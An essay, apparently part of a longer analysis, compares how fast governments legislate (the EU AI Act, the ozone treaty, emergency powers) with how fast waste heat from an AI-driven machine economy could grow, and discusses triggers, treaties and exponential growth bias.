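
### The steps of a response

Someone first has to notice the harm and trace it to a cause. Governments then have to agree on what to do, turn the agreement into law and enforce it. Even after that, people have to live through the harm that can no longer be prevented. These steps can overlap or happen in a different order. With CFCs, chemists had identified the cause 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

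Institutions can be late to notice rapid growth because official statistics are slow. The tables Binder used to estimate growth come from a survey the American government runs every five years. The results take years to compile, so the newest tables describe 2017. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold between two surveys.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) examines this problem for robots and other AI-controlled machines. Liu suggests measuring how quickly governments can learn about such machines by how often companies report on them, how late the reports arrive and what share of the machines they cover. Today's best-known figure is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, which was 177 worldwide in 2024, but it does not show which tasks the robots have taken over or whether they run on general AI models.

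In Liu's scheme, a government counts as having responded once it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or pays to help those affected. Public statements and early consultations do not count. Even this standard is too loose for a harm that could kill most people, because the harm keeps growing during a formal review.

Institutions could also have little earlier work to build on when they trace the harm to a cause and agree on a remedy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents on AI. The documents rarely discussed environmental harm or the risks of many AI systems interacting, and when they did, it was seldom in detail. Waste heat from competing automated firms would involve both. The study counted only documents about AI, so general environmental laws may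 still cover part of the problem.

### Six and a half years for the EU AI Act

Laws can take years to make and apply. The European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier AI systems, took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and national governments settled their position in December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024), and negotiators reached a deal that December. The final votes and a check of the wording took several more months, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

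The EU AI Act's rules apply in stages. Bans on the most harmful practices came first, in February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, or a year later for systems built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities they needed. It entered into force six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

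The first high-risk rules apply in December 2027, 6.6 years after the proposal. Lawmakers took half of that time to make the law, and the other half is for preparing to apply it. A harm that stood at one percent of the lethal level on the day of the proposal and doubled every year would become lethal 11 days after those rules began to apply.

The AI Act was not a response to an emergency, and lawmakers intended part of the delay to give companies time to comply. The same institutions can move faster. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and the ban began to apply less than seven months later, though it was a narrow addition to an existing law.

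In other ways, 6.6 years is too short. It leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and draft a proposal, and it applies to countries that already share a parliament. A worldwide limit on waste heat would probably need a treaty first.

Laws can also become outdated before they apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Some rules depend on how much computing power developers use to train a model, but developers can now also improve its results by using more when it answers. A limit on waste heat should stay relevant longer, because a terawatt of heat warms the planet equally whichever machine releases it.

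### Which responses would be in time

The next table compares three response times with the four doubling times for a machine economy. One month is a plausible time for an emergency order under existing powers. The other two response times come from the ozone treaty, which came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole and 13 years after the prediction of ozone loss. The first figure in each cell is the share of the warning time left if governments detect the harm at one percent of the lethal level. The second is the highest detection threshold that would still leave enough time for the response.

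| Doubling time | Warning time from one percent | One-month response | Two-year response | 13-year response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 13 years | 99 percent left; 97 percent | 85 percent left; 50 percent | 2 percent left; 1.1 percent |
| One year | 6.6 years | 99 percent left; 94 percent | 70 percent left; 25 percent | Too late; 0.01 percent |
| Three months | 20 months | 95 percent left; 79 percent | Too late; 0.4 percent | Too late; 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ percent |
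| Two weeks | 13 weeks | 67 percent left; 22 percent | Too late; 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ percent | Too late; 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent |

In five of the twelve combinations, the response comes too late. A 13-year response is in time only if the harm doubles every two years, and then with less than four months to spare. If committed harm added an eighth to the damage, that response would also be too late. A two-year response is in time for doubling times of one or two years but not for shorter ones. A response as slow as the AI Act's would use half of the warning time if the harm doubled every two years, and nearly all of it if the harm doubled every year.

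Some of the thresholds are too low to be practical. If waste heat from machines doubled every three months and governments needed 13 years to respond, they would have to detect it at 1.6 watts, less than a small light bulb uses. In practice, they would need a limit in place before growth began.

Whether a response comes in time depends mostly on the response time divided by the doubling time. If this ratio is more than 6.6, a response that starts when the harm is at one percent of the lethal level comes too late. Slowing growth so that the harm doubles every two years instead of every year adds as much warning time as detecting it at a hundredth of that size. Better detection is enough only when the response would otherwise be slightly too late. For example, a two-year response to a harm that doubles every three months would be in time if governments detected the harm at 0.4 percent of the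 lethal level instead of one percent, which seems achievable.

An institution that could have responded in time may fail to if it relies on the wrong instrument. Thermometer readings lag behind waste heat, so if waste heat doubled every year, thermometers would leave only 4.4 years to respond after showing one percent of a lethal warming. That is enough time for a two-year response, but not for one as slow as the AI Act.

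### One permissive state

The response times assume that governments eventually agree. Binder doubts that they could agree to ban a machine economy. If one American state banned robots, companies would build in the next state, which would collect the profits. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation would never go away, and Binder concludes that someone would give in to it.

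If so, the last response time in the table should be infinite, and every doubling time would eventually be fatal. But a partial agreement could still gain a lot of time. Suppose waste heat is at one percent of the lethal level and every country stops growing except one, which has a hundredth of the world's machines and doubles them every year. The total heat then takes 13.3 years to become lethal, twice as long as if every country had grown at that rate. If that country had a quarter of the machines, the agreement would gain only two years.

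The other countries would also start out much stronger. A country with a hundredth of the world's machines would have to double them every year for more than six years to catch up with the rest combined, and until then the others could threaten it with sanctions or force. Their lead might shrink faster than this calculation implies, because investors would move their money and perhaps their machines to the permissive country. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly expect that a country that waived its planning rules and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry.

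Binder's argument is also about whether countries would allow robots at all, and a limit on heat would be less restrictive. A country could keep its robots and move some of them into orbit, or let them multiply only as fast as they became more efficient. No government would want to overheat its own population, but the danger is that each would prefer the others to make the cuts, as with greenhouse gases. A country that allowed an extra power station would keep all the profit but suffer only part of the harm.

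### Human decisions at the usual pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned more with whether governments could keep up than with whether they would agree. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will probably see a century of technological progress in less than a decade. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, and many institutions have fixed schedules.

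To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Equivalently, technology would advance at its normal speed, but everyone would be awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

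During the coronavirus pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on emergency approval of a vaccine almost a month after the manufacturer announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have contributed to the delay. A harm that doubled every two weeks would more than double during that notice period.

Their argument corresponds to moving down a column of the table. A two-year response uses 15 percent of the warning time when a harm doubles every two years and 30 percent when it doubles every year, but it would need 120 percent when the harm doubles every three months. An institution that always takes two years to respond would therefore act with time to spare in the first two cases and too late in the third.

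How much this matters depends on new technology. A government that took two years to respond would act too late only at the two shortest doubling times, which depend on better methods or new inventions. A century of progress in a decade would make those more likely.

### A slow start that everyone can see

The slow start that Binder predicts is probably the most important of several things that could give governments more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a slow start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

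If all energy use followed Binder's path for electricity, doubling in four years, then in two, and then every 1.2 years, waste heat would rise from today's level to a lethal one in 13.8 years. Governments that responded as soon as the building boom began would have just enough time for a 13-year response. If they waited until the heat reached one percent of the lethal level, they would have about eight years left, enough for something like the AI Act but not for a 13-year response.

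Governments would notice the boom almost immediately. Binder predicts that investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and that prices of physical goods would rise at first. But agreeing on limits could take longer, because the boom might also draw more people into factory work for a while. Limits would be least popular at this stage, when they would be most useful, because voters would see plenty of jobs and a harm still well below one percent of the lethal level.

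### Emergency powers and limits set in advance

Governments can sometimes act within days. Binder mentions that the American government put temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, days after its release. A government that could limit a machine economy this quickly would act soon enough at all four doubling times, although a harm that doubled every two weeks would still grow 4.5-fold during a one-month response.

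But the export controls applied to one company's product in one country. To stop waste heat from growing, governments would have to restrict factories and power stations worldwide, including some that would supply people's food and water. Emergency powers can let governments act without waiting for legislation, but they do not get countries to agree, and they are no use if people can no longer switch the machines off.

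Limits already in force when growth begins avoid much of this delay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that institutions' safeguards may still be adequate even if AI changes faster than institutions can respond, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. If countries had already agreed on a maximum heat release, they would only have to enforce it.

A limit could also take effect automatically at an agreed signal. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose defining a trigger point for the start of rapid AI progress, for example when AI does half of machine learning researchers' work. Otherwise, they argue, each step may look too modest for people to agree that something serious is happening. Liu wants governments to link similar triggers to regular reports on where companies use robots and the effects. For waste heat, a trigger could be a year in which world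 energy use grew by more than a quarter. Countries would still have to obey the limit once it became expensive, and the permissive state would be no less tempted.

### Acting on a prediction

Governments could also start responding before any harm is measurable, as the United States did when it banned most CFC spray cans. Acting on a prediction is the only realistic way to meet the smallest thresholds in the table. With yearly doubling and a 13-year response, for example, the 0.01 percent threshold is less than a twentieth of the heat that human energy use already releases.

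Scientists have warned about waste heat since the 1960s, but no treaty limits it. That was reasonable at the growth rates of the past half-century. The response to ozone depletion is a more worrying precedent, because early predictions led governments to stop using CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators. Limiting the growth of an entire economy would cost far more than replacing CFCs in either product, so governments might well wait for measured damage before agreeing to it.

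### AI help with analysis and drafting

AI could speed up the response as well as the harm. It could track energy use in real time, test explanations, and draft laws and technical standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become better than people at forecasting and policy advice, and think it could help countries verify that others are keeping an agreement.

Late standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules, so faster drafting would have helped. If AI had halved the time taken by every stage of the AI Act, the law would have taken 3.3 years, half the warning time for a harm that doubled every year. AI would have had to cut the process to a quarter of its actual length to be in time for a harm that doubled every three months, and to a twenty-sixth, or about three months, for one that doubled every two weeks.

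Cuts that large seem unlikely while people still make the decisions. The AI Act took almost eight months to enter into force after negotiators agreed on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even superintelligent AI might not greatly speed up treaty negotiations. They add that, as of 2025, American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models. Governments could remove that obstacle now, and training officials early would help more than giving them new tools in the middle of a crisis.

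### What exponential growth bias adds

The calculations assume that governments know the doubling time exactly and start responding as soon as they detect the harm, so none of the failures in the table involves a mistake about growth. Exponential growth bias could only make their position worse, by persuading them that they have time to wait.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe two reasons officials might act late. They may underestimate growth themselves, or they may understand it but answer to voters who do not. Teichman and Zamir cite the slow responses to the coronavirus and climate change as consistent with this, but acknowledge that the evidence cannot support strong claims about causes. Nearly all the experiments tested individuals deciding alone, not governments.

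Training and models reduce the bias but don't remove it. Teichman and Zamir report that advanced students of economics and business still underestimated exponential growth, though less than other students did. They also describe an April 2020 survey that asked how many coronavirus cases the United Kingdom would have by the end of the year. The median answer was 4 million among experts and 250,000 among laypeople. The actual number was about 6.4 million.

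The experts' estimates were too low by 0.7 doublings and the laypeople's by 4.7. The survey tested more than judgement of growth, since people also had to guess what the government would do and how the virus would behave, but the gap still gives a rough idea of the political problem. If a government detected a harm at one percent of the lethal level and waited 4.7 doublings for voters to catch up, it would have just under two doublings left. If the harm doubled every year, a two-year response would be slightly too late.

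Frequent feedback can help people predict growth more accurately. In an experiment that Teichman and Zamir cite, people predicted the next number in a growing series 100 times and saw the right answer after each prediction. Their predictions were very accurate. But officials usually need forecasts several doublings ahead, and by the time they learn that such a forecast was wrong, most of the warning time is gone.

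A government can avoid most of the damage from its own bias by starting at once instead of waiting for a forecast to look urgent. Suppose it needs two years to respond and the harm doubles every year. If it waits until two years seem to be left, it will have only 1.7 years if it makes an error like that of the median American in Levy and Tasoff's sample. With an error like the one Wagenaar and Sagaria found with tables of numbers, it could have less than five months. If it starts when the harm is at one percent of the catastrophic level, neither error reduces the time it has to respond.

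### Experts, courts and incentives

Teichman and Zamir recommend giving experts a larger role, because experts can use models where politicians would rely on intuition. Their example is Britain's Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008. The committee advises on a greenhouse gas emissions limit for each five-year period, and elected politicians make the final decision. A similar body could track waste heat, but it would have to revise its advice much more often than every five years.

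They also want officials to explain growth to the public in doubling times, which Schonger and Sele found people understand more easily than growth rates. This might shorten the wait for voters, and it costs almost nothing.

Courts could either delay or speed up a response. A judge who underestimates growth may strike down an early measure as disproportionate because the harm still looks negligible. Teichman and Zamir ask judges to consider that harsh measures taken early may do less damage than gradual ones that fail. Courts can also order governments to act, and courts in Germany and the Netherlands have ordered theirs to cut carbon emissions. When a harm doubles quickly, judges can probably help more by letting early measures stand than by ordering new ones, because a government has to lose a lawsuit before a court can order it to act.

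These remedies work best when officials or voters have misjudged the growth, and do much less when a government has judged it correctly but still prefers to wait. Teichman and Zamir attribute part of the slow response to climate change to the bias, but a country that understood the climate perfectly would still have an incentive to let others pay for cutting emissions. Misjudgment and poor incentives are hard to tell apart in practice because both cause delay. One test is whether a government acts sooner after it receives and believes a correct forecast. If it does not, the problem is probably its incentives.

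Binder's permissive state allows the machines because it knows how fast they will multiply, and a better forecast would only make them more attractive. To dissuade it, other countries would have to change what it stands to gain, through sanctions or by offering it a share of their own output. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a bargain is possible because the gains would be so large that a guaranteed share could be worth more than a chance of winning everything. They advise countries to agree early, while nobody knows who will be ahead, since a country that had already won would have little reason to share.
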